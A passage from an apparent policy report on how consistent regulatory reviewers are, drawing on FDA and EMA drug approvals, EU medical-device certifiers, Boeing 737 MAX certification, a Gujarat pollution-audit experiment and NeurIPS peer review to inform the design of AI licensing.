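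Other disagreements were matters of judgment. The FDA approved Endari, a treatment for sickle cell disease, because patients who took it in a trial made fewer hospital visits for pain crises than those on a placebo. EMA's committee concluded that the main study did not show such an effect.

The two agencies evaluate drugs independently but confer often. EMA describes joint working groups on subjects such as cancer drugs, statistics and rare diseases, and an EMA official attributed the agencies' high agreement to investment in this cooperation since 2003. An AI licensing office could encourage similar cooperation among its reviewers, although, as with joint training, they might then share mistakes.

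### Less evidence, less agreement

An agreement rate of 91% is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems if both agencies approve nearly everything. If each had approved 90% of the 107 applications, they would have agreed on 82% by chance alone. Each would have refused about 11 drugs, for about 21 refusals in total, and in nine of those cases the other agency would have approved the drug. A company refused by one agency would have had roughly a 40% chance that the other disagreed.

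Requests for special status avoid this problem, because the agencies turn down about half of them. The FDA's "breakthrough therapy" designation and the EMA's PRIME scheme both give extra advice and attention to promising drugs for serious conditions, often based on small early trials. In *Considering Global Development* (2022), Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues, who work at the two agencies, found 151 requests that companies made to both programs by the end of 2020. Both agencies granted 42 and both denied 51 (counting withdrawn requests as denials), so they agreed on 62%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

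Hanaizi and colleagues used internal files to explain the 58 splits. In seven cases the companies had submitted different data. In 13 the programs' rules differed, usually because EMA considered the drug too far along in development for PRIME, and in four the existing treatments differed between the regions. For the remaining 34 drugs, the agencies interpreted the same data differently. Seven of these were cancer drugs, and the FDA accepted them all while EMA denied them all, which suggests a difference in leniency. The pattern was weaker across all 34, of which EMA denied 23 and the FDA 11.

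Under the model from the first section, when about half of requests pass, disagreement on 38% implies a correlation of about 0.36 between the agencies' judgments. Leaving out the 24 disagreements that had other causes lowers the rate to 27% and raises the correlation to about 0.67. The second correlation is probably too high, since some of the 93 agreements may also have involved different data or rules. For full applications, if each agency approved nine in ten, the same model gives a correlation of about 0.8. Hanaizi and colleagues expected more agreement on full applications because preliminary evidence leaves more to judgment.

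The agencies agree much more often on generic drugs, which are copies of medicines they already know well. Kadam, an FDA officer, reports 95% agreement on generics that the same company submitted to both agencies between 2017 and 2020. Safety evidence on a new frontier model is probably more like the evidence from an early drug trial than that in a generic application, so the lower correlations are the better guide for AI licensing.

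### Disagreements that the records miss

Even when both agencies approve a drug, they may approve different things. *FDA first to global follow-on* (2026) examined 28 cancer drugs that EMA approved after the FDA had approved them through a fast-track route. For 19 of them, EMA relied on the same main trial as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis, such as which patients to count or when to cut off the data. Similarly, two reviewers in an AI licensing regime might both approve a model, one for the general public and the other only for vetted customers, and a simple count would record them as agreeing.

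Lists of approved drugs can overstate how often the agencies disagree. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, counted 185 new drugs that only the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, and 42 that only EMA approved. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, studied 814 FDA approvals of drugs for rare diseases (orphan drugs) and found that EMA had not authorized 271 of them for the same use by the end of 2023. EMA had refused only nine. Companies had withdrawn 11 applications, and some other drugs had left the market or gained approval later. Ding and colleagues conclude that companies never submitted most of the rest, about 200, perhaps because they expected too little profit in Europe.

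Withdrawn applications have the opposite effect, because a company that expects a refusal can withdraw before it is issued. *New drug submissions in Canada* counted 257 approvals and two rejections by Health Canada, along with 14 withdrawn submissions. The official rejection rate was under 1%, but counting withdrawals as failures would make it about 6%. Some of the drugs that failed in Canada had approval from the FDA or EMA.

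If an AI licensing office published only its final decisions, its reviewers would appear to approve almost everything and agree with one another. Developers that expected a refusal would not apply or would withdraw, and the final decisions would not show earlier disagreements among reviewers. To measure consistency, the office would need to keep withdrawn applications and reviewers' draft opinions.

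### Fast and slow divisions

The FDA divides drug review among specialist divisions, as the patent office does with its art units. *An FDA Report Card* (DiMasi, Milne and Tabarrok, 2014) compared 12 divisions that together approved 184 new drugs from 2004 to 2012. The median approval took nearly 600 days in the Neurology division and under 200 in Oncology and in Antivirals. The fast divisions had more work than the others, and DiMasi and colleagues found no sign that their drugs were simpler or less safe. They concluded that some divisions were more productive. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favors lighter regulation, published the report.

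FDA staff, including the head of its drug center, offered a different explanation the next year. The FDA gives "priority review" to drugs that would be a significant advance, which shortens the target review time from ten months to six. Mezher (2015), in *What Causes Variations in Review at CDER*, reports that the staff analyzed 250 drugs and found a strong correlation between a division's speed and its share of priority reviews. Cancer and antiviral drugs often qualified, while psychiatric and skin drugs in the sample never did.

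Priority review explains part of the gap but can't directly account for all of it, because the priority and standard targets differ by four months and the gap between Neurology and the fastest divisions was more than a year. The typical neurology drug took nearly 600 days, about twice the standard ten months, which means many must have missed their target or gone through more than one round of review. The data don't show whether this was because the neurology reviewers were strict, the drugs were weak or the evidence was hard to interpret. Neither analysis included refused drugs, so neither could measure leniency.

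### The dispute over deadlines

Until 1992 the FDA faced no binding deadline for reviewing new drugs. Then Congress let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to finish 90% of reviews on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs and, at first, twelve for others. If the agency missed the target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

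In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They found that 14% of drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3% of other drugs.

The FDA objected at once. It could not reproduce the numbers, and a senior official pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, set out the errors in a letter to the journal. Carpenter conceded that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records were also missing many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals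 Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

The correction cut the ratio between the two groups from nearly fivefold to threefold. The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, but with so few drugs, reclassifying a handful could change the result a lot. In Carpenter's count, only 28% of approvals came near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with the official's "vast majority". The two sides probably counted deadlines differently.

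Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, re-examined the question using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. The evidence on timing is strong. After the deadlines took effect, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and its chances then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month, then moved to the tenth when Congress shortened the deadline to ten months in 1997.

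Carpenter and colleagues compared later safety problems among 337 drugs approved after the FDA began working to review deadlines, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. The second figure is likely to be imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The researchers suspect that reviewers short of time neglected the last steps of the review, which include settling the label warnings and the plans for managing risks.

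Another possible explanation is that the drugs approved at the deadline were riskier to begin with. The comparison group includes drugs that the FDA approved early, which may have been the easy cases, and drugs that it approved late, sometimes after the company had supplied more data. Adjusting for disease and novelty only partly addresses this. The study also leaves out refused drugs, even though a refusal meets the deadline as well as an approval does. Carpenter and colleagues note that refusing a drug often just returns the work to the company, with much less danger to the FDA's reputation. Some hurried reviewers may therefore have refused good drugs, and the study's data would not show it.

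Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern where no law sets a date. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of drug approvals came in December, more than twice what an even spread over the year would give. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. The study links drugs approved in these surges to more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs reviewed fastest. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators hurry to meet informal production targets. Harder cases could also cluster at the end of the year for other reasons, but it is less clear why they would than with a fixed deadline.

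The bunching of approvals before deadlines is well established. The link to safety is more likely than not real, since it held up after the correction and reappeared in other countries with a different kind of deadline, but its size is uncertain. If it is real, the decision on a drug depends partly on when the reviewer receives the file, which is occasion noise. An AI licensing office under a statutory deadline could reduce this danger by spreading its deadlines over the year and letting reviewers extend some of them without a financial penalty.

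### How companies improve their chances

A drug company can influence a reviewer's decision by choosing what its trials measure. Showing that a drug prolongs life may take many years, so companies often propose a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result or scan that is supposed to predict a real benefit. The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm removed deposits of a protein called amyloid from patients' brains, but its two main trials conflicted on whether it slowed the disease. The FDA approved it in 2021 because of the effect on amyloid, and EMA's committee recommended against approving it later that year. An AI developer could similarly report how often its model refuses dangerous requests, which is easy to measure and improve, when the reviewer needs to know how much harm a determined user could do with the model.

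Companies can also define the use of a drug narrowly. US law gives companies tax credits and seven years of market exclusivity for drugs that treat rare diseases, and the FDA counts some small genetic subsets of common diseases as rare diseases. Ding and colleagues give the example of pembrolizumab (Keytruda), the world's best-selling drug in 2023 and 2024. The FDA repeatedly approved it for uses with orphan status, while EMA, which has stricter rules about subsets, gave none of the drug's uses that status. Defining a use narrowly is legal and can be good for safety, but the benefit to the company depends on how an agency defines disease categories.

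Resubmission is less of a problem for drugs than for patents, because a drug company that receives a complete response letter usually has to submit new data. Most companies did so in the second-round approvals that Kashoki and colleagues studied. An AI licensing office could also require new data with a resubmission.

The best protection against selective evidence is to settle the tests in advance. Before a main trial begins, a company can ask the FDA for a written agreement on its design, and the FDA may then depart from that agreement only if an important scientific problem emerges. If the company later replaces a disappointing endpoint with a better-looking one, the FDA's statistician will notice. For AI, a reviewer and a developer could agree before testing on the tasks, the number of attempts and the score that would count as a failure. This would be harder for AI because drug trials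 take years, while a new model can appear in months with abilities that nobody planned to test.

### Frameworks, committees and appeals

The FDA has tried to make its reviewers' reasoning more uniform. Its benefit-risk framework is a table in which reviewers describe the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each, they record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions in another. The framework has no score or formula, so two reviewers can fill in the same table and weigh the contents differently, but it makes it easier to find where they disagree.

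FDA staff who review vaccines and gene therapies must use a standard form for their memos, and the drug center introduced a shared memo for the whole team partly to make its divisions more consistent, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA 'Uni-Review' Rolls Out*. A shared memo removes repetition and late surprises, but it may also lead specialists to settle their differences before anyone else can see them, which would make disagreement harder for the office to measure.

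Advisory committees are more open, since their members usually vote in public. Joseph Daval and colleagues reported in 2023 that the FDA's decisions had matched 88% of committee votes between 2010 and 2021. The FDA approved 97% of drugs after a favorable vote but refused only about two thirds of those the committee had voted against. The exceptions included Aduhelm, which the FDA approved although no committee member had voted that the evidence showed it worked. The FDA tends to convene committees for difficult applications, so the 88% figure does not measure how often outside experts would agree with it on ordinary ones. Because committees only advise, their votes can show the public that a decision is surprising but cannot prevent it.

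A company that disagrees with a refusal can use formal dispute resolution, which is an appeal to the official above the one who signed the decision. Appeals go up one level at a time, and the FDA aims to answer within 30 days. The company may not add new data, so the second official judges the same file as the first. Each appeal is therefore a small test of consistency, but not a blind one, because the second official knows the first decision and may have to keep working with the person who made it. As with patents, companies can appeal refusals, but patients have no equivalent way to challenge an approval.

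### Overruled reviewers and faster reviews since 2025

Senior FDA officials overruled their reviewers well before 2025. In 2016 the head of the drug center approved eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, against the advice of the review team and a 7-to-6 committee vote. In 2024 Peter Marks, who led the center for vaccines and gene therapies, widened the approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease, although his reviewers doubted that it worked. The FDA narrowed the approval in 2025 after patients died of liver failure. The reviewers' main concern had been whether the therapy worked, so the deaths don't prove that they were right.

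Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, overruled staff in the other direction, limiting two Covid-19 vaccines, from Novavax and Moderna, to older people and those at higher risk. Memos that the FDA released in July 2025 show that reviewers had supported broader use. In February 2026 the center declined to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, objecting to the older vaccine used for comparison in the trial. Moderna replied that FDA staff had accepted that design before the trial began. About a week later, after meeting with the company, the center agreed to review the vaccine.

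These cases show a weakness in the FDA's system that doesn't appear in the comparison with the EMA. Teams, templates and early advice may bring staff reviewers close to agreement, but the result still depends on the most senior official, and a new director can make the standard stricter or looser. Political appointees might have an even greater interest in AI licensing decisions. If they had to publish their reasons for overruling a reviewer, as the FDA eventually did, outsiders could at least count how often it happened.

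The FDA has also had fewer people and set itself shorter deadlines. In March 2025 the government announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs. It said drug reviewers would keep theirs, but they depend on colleagues who schedule meetings, manage data and write policy. In June the FDA announced a new priority voucher, which promises a decision in one to two months to companies whose drugs serve national priorities. Reviewers may manage that safely for a few drugs if they see much of the evidence in advance and get extra help. The deadline studies give reason to worry about reviews done without that early access and help, and safety problems can take years to appear. Because officials choose who receives a voucher, two similar drugs can now get very different amounts of scrutiny.

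Another change in 2025 should make inconsistency easier to find. The FDA had long kept its refusal letters confidential, so outsiders relied on what companies chose to disclose. In July it published more than 200 letters for drugs it had later approved, and in September it added letters for drugs it had not approved. Researchers can now check whether a flaw that led the FDA to refuse one application was also present in one it approved.

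The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to summarize documents and help with reviews. Within weeks, employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes invented studies. Reviewers can catch such errors by checking a summary against the raw data, but those short of time are most likely to skip the check.

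## Reviewers paid or employed by the applicant

The FDA collects fees from drug companies, but a company can't choose its reviewers or go to another agency. In some other systems, the reviewer depends on the applicant for future work, pay or promotion. Medical device makers in Europe hire their own certifiers, and Boeing's employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX airliner. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors, and an experiment there tested what happens when they can't. AI licensing could create the same dependence, since the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organizations.

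### How European device makers choose a certifier

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may market a medical device. The European Union gives that job to certifiers called notified bodies, as Deborah Cohen explained in *Notified bodies* (2012). A government regulator in each country oversees these private, third-party assessors. The maker of an implant compiles the evidence, then commissions and pays a notified body to review it, according to *From embodiment to evidence*, a study of patients with failed hip implants. If the notified body approves, the maker puts a "CE" mark on the implant and may sell it throughout the EU.

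Andrew Miller, who chaired the science committee of the UK House of Commons, described the weaknesses of this system in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2013). Europe had more than 70 notified bodies, and a maker could apply to any of them. If one refused, the maker could try another, and the refusal stayed confidential. Makers could also support an application with clinical data on a similar device instead of data on their own. A series of small changes, each approved because the device resembled the previous one, could produce a very different implant. An AI developer could similarly argue that each new version of a model resembles the approved version before it.

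### The fictitious hip implant

In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as a company with a new hip implant. The implant was fictitious, modeled on one that its maker had recalled in 2010 over safety. Godlee (2012) reports in *Undercover action* that the reporters approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies and eventually sent their full dossier to one. That body was happy with the design and said it would approve the implant, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit.

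Newcastle University's summary of the *Telegraph* report describes provisional approvals in Slovakia and the Czech Republic. A representative of one notified body said it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients, and its fee depended on whether the application passed. The reporters also went to Seoul, where a company calling itself the "exclusive partner" of a Czech notified body offered to help them. It claimed more than 1,000 clients and promised a competitive fee, as Cohen describes in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (2012).

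The investigation can't show how many notified bodies would have approved the implant, because the reporters did not send the dossier to a random sample. The factory visit might also have exposed the deception. Miller's committee heard no criticism of the British bodies, and he conceded that nobody knew how common reviewer shopping was. But a maker needed only one approval to sell across Europe, so a few lenient certifiers could let through devices that all the strict ones would reject.

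Letting applicants try several certifiers makes certification less reliable, even if the certifiers are equally strict on average. Suppose each of 14 certifiers has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a bad device, and their mistakes are unrelated. A maker that must accept one certifier's verdict has a 5% chance of approval, but a maker that can go on to the next certifier after each refusal has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Shopping therefore turns noise among reviewers into bias toward approval, because the applicant can ignore refusals and needs only one mistaken approval. Device makers chose their certifiers openly, whereas patent applicants can at most influence which examiner they get.

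### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 but never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French regulators discovered the silicone when they inspected the factory in 2010, and a French court later convicted the company's founder of fraud.

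Miller called the affair a deliberate fraud rather than a failure of the regulatory system. Such a fraud might also have deceived a government inspector who announced every visit, so this case is weaker evidence about reviewers' dependence on applicants than the fictitious hip case. But it does show how little a certifier had to check. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. A certifier that did more than the rules required would have spent more money and annoyed its client.

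### Tighter rules, long delays

In 2017 the EU adopted a stricter regulation, which took effect for most devices in 2021. Experts from several countries now help assess each notified body before it can certify devices. Notified bodies must make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years, though Miller's committee had wanted audits at least once a year. For certain high-risk implants, an independent expert panel can examine the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

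The regulation also limits how device makers can shop around for a notified body, the organization that certifies their devices. A maker may not apply to two at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. But makers still choose their notified body and pay its fees.

Notified bodies struggled to handle the extra work, and the EU extended the transition periods several times, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. An official evaluation concluded that the new rules had caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices, as Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service reports. The shortage of capacity may have had one benefit, because a notified body with a long queue has less to fear from losing a client.

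In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the system by setting time limits for assessments (Baker McKenzie, *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025) and reducing the involvement of notified bodies (Crowell & Moring, *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro*, 2025). A separate draft would standardize notified bodies' timelines and make their costs more transparent (Reed Smith, *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*). Uniform timelines would stop notified bodies from competing on speed, but the drug studies suggest that deadlines can hurry reviewers into approvals.

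The outcome will directly affect some AI products. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 that medical devices containing AI would stay fully under the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Notified bodies that assess high-risk AI devices will therefore have to meet that law's requirements too.

### Boeing employees with government authority

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA decides which parts of this work to delegate, and it has long delegated some to the manufacturer's employees, who know the design best and far outnumber the FAA's own engineers. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives check whether designs meet federal rules and approve documents on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays and manages them, and it also selected them when it developed the 737 MAX.

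The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators suspected new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down to prevent a stall. In both crashes, it apparently did so because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the plane was about to stall, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

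Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. The original design acted only in sharp maneuvers at high speed, and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. It could also act repeatedly if the faulty reading continued. Boeing had assessed the hazard of the earlier version, and the assessment it gave the FAA did not reflect the change. The inspector general of the US transportation department later found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements did not.

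### What the FAA did not know

After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA to examine the certification, which led to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function, according to Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the FAA was too little involved, and knew too little about MCAS, to properly judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The panel also found too few FAA specialists on the project and signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who held FAA authority, according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*.

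The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that at least four authorized representatives knew about the test and that none told the FAA.

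The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. But the international panel, which the FAA had commissioned, also found pressure on Boeing's representatives and limited FAA involvement. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure.

Dependence was only part of the problem, because an independent reviewer who received the same incomplete documents could also have missed the danger. The four representatives are better evidence that dependence affects reviews, because they had information that the FAA lacked and did not pass it on. However, nobody has proved that they kept quiet because Boeing employed them.

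Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and can fine supervisors who interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can override pilots' commands. Before the FAA delegates decisions about a new critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

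Boeing still employs the representatives. An expert panel required by law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganized how they were managed and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and furlough decisions. An AI licensing agency that delegated tests to a developer's staff would face the same problem. The agency could itself run any test on which approval mainly depends.

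### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest evidence about reviewers' financial dependence on applicants comes from pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the regulator a report.

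The rules already barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

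- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

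Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. Duflo and colleagues could then compare auditors' accuracy under the two systems.

| Result near the end of the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
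| Repeat measurements of particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over repeat measurements, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average underreporting, all pollutants, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors seem to have invented readings just below the limit, which were less likely to attract the regulator's attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Advance notice of visits can't explain much of the gap between the old system's readings and the repeat measurements, though some plants could have cleaned up for the day and produced honest low readings. Auditors under the new system also announced their visits, and their readings were much closer to the repeat measurements.

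About 30% of plants filed no audit report in any given year, which could have distorted the comparison if different kinds of plants did not file under each system. Duflo and colleagues adjusted for plant characteristics, and the main result hardly changed.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It closed plants, or threatened to, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants under the old system contributed much of it, and when Duflo and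 colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which part of the new system worked

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got every part. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately.

They found weaker evidence about individual parts. When bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after adjustment for earlier trends. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading repeated at one plant also became more accurate at other plants, perhaps because they realized that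 checks were possible.

In the experiment, nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did in the second. The same firms reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Higher income alone doesn't explain the improvement either, since a firm could have spent the extra money on all its audits.

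Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency, which would work against the checks. If auditors were assigned at random but paid too little to cover the work, they still could not do it properly. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

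The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat made random assignment standard in 2015 and now uses software to choose the auditor. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that require random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, so companies may still have some influence over who audits them.

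An AI licensing agency could copy the central fund and random assignment if it had several qualified assessors to choose from. An assessor might need months to understand a developer's models and safeguards, so the agency could assign each assessor to a developer for a few years at a time. Duflo and colleagues likewise suggest longer assignments in financial auditing, because learning a client's books is expensive.

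### Consistent leniency

Depending on the applicant for income makes reviewers lenient. When applicants choose who reviews them, strict reviewers lose clients until they relax their standards or leave the market, and those who remain tend to agree. Reviewers employed by the applicant all have the same reason to avoid reporting bad news. In the terms of Kahneman's equation, both groups' judgments are biased but have little noise.

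The particle readings in Gujarat show how misleading agreement can then be. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit. Two auditors with that approval rate would have agreed on 87% of plants (0.93² + 0.07²) even if their reports were unrelated. The repeat measurements found only 41% within the limit, so at least 52 of every 93 reports of compliance were probably false. Neither a noise audit nor a comparison of approval rates would have revealed this, because nearly every auditor approved nearly every plant. When auditors became more honest, their readings varied more, because the plants differed.

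An agency can detect consistent leniency only with evidence from someone who does not depend on the applicant. It could repeat a random sample of an assessor's tests, as the engineering colleges did, or submit an application with a known flaw, as the reporters did with the hip implant. Repeating an AI capability test would show whether the assessor had reported the result honestly, but no instrument can measure whether the assessor was right to call the remaining risk acceptable.

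## Scientific peer review and the value of panels

Experts must judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable, much as they judge whether a scientific paper deserves publication. The organizers of a major AI conference have twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which is probably the closest anyone has come to the double review that a licensing agency would need. The conference doesn't pay its reviewers and authors can't hire them, so financial dependence on the applicant can't explain their disagreements. Research funders have run similar tests on grant applications, and some also measured what happens when reviewers meet to discuss their scores.

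### Two committees for each paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sends each submitted paper to at least three reviewers. The authors reply to the reviews, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends whether to accept it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes an experiment that Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees review each one separately.

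The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment after submissions had grown to more than 9,000. For each chosen paper, they recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then divided them at random between two copies of the paper (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The committees did not know that a second copy existed.

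The table compares the results with what would happen if each committee accepted the same share of papers but picked them at random.

| Result | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Same, by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 50.6% |
| Same, by chance | 75% | 77.3% |

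The committees disagreed roughly a third less often than they would have by chance, but a second committee would still have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is imprecise, because each committee accepted only about 43 papers, but the larger experiment gave almost the same result.

The 2021 figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves these papers out, which raises the share of split decisions to 26.6%. Random decisions would then split on about 39% of papers, so the comparison with chance hardly changes. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had given them higher scores, which could have made a split more likely. Only two of these papers were accepted, so this can't explain many of the 203 splits.

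The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59 in 2021. With that correlation and the actual acceptance rate, the model in the first section predicts split decisions on about 22% of papers, close to the 23% observed. With a 50% acceptance rate, it predicts split decisions on about 30%.

### Borderline papers and missed flaws

Many of the splits were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues treated those papers as agreements, the rate of disagreement fell from 23% to 16%. The researchers also showed chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and the committees had no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right.

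Other splits were more serious. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. A licensing agency that saw only one committee's decision would have had no warning that it was in doubt.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to personal opinion. They divided the variation in the 2014 scores into three parts: the quality that reviewers agreed on, each reviewer's general generosity, and each reviewer's opinion of the particular paper. Agreed quality and opinion of the particular paper each made up nearly half of the variation, and generosity only about 9%. In Kahneman's terms, level noise was much smaller than pattern noise. Correcting for lenient and strict reviewers would have removed only about a sixth of the noise, so an AI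 licensing office that equalized its reviewers' approval rates could still have most of its inconsistency left.

Selecting reviewers carefully may not help much either. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 grant reviews at four Norwegian funders. They found that most of the factors they examined, including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, had only small effects on agreement.

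### Whether limited space explains the disagreement

A conference has limited space, so it must reject some good papers, and two committees may reject different ones. A licensing agency could approve every model that meets its standard. If limited space caused most of the disagreement at NeurIPS, license reviewers should agree more often.

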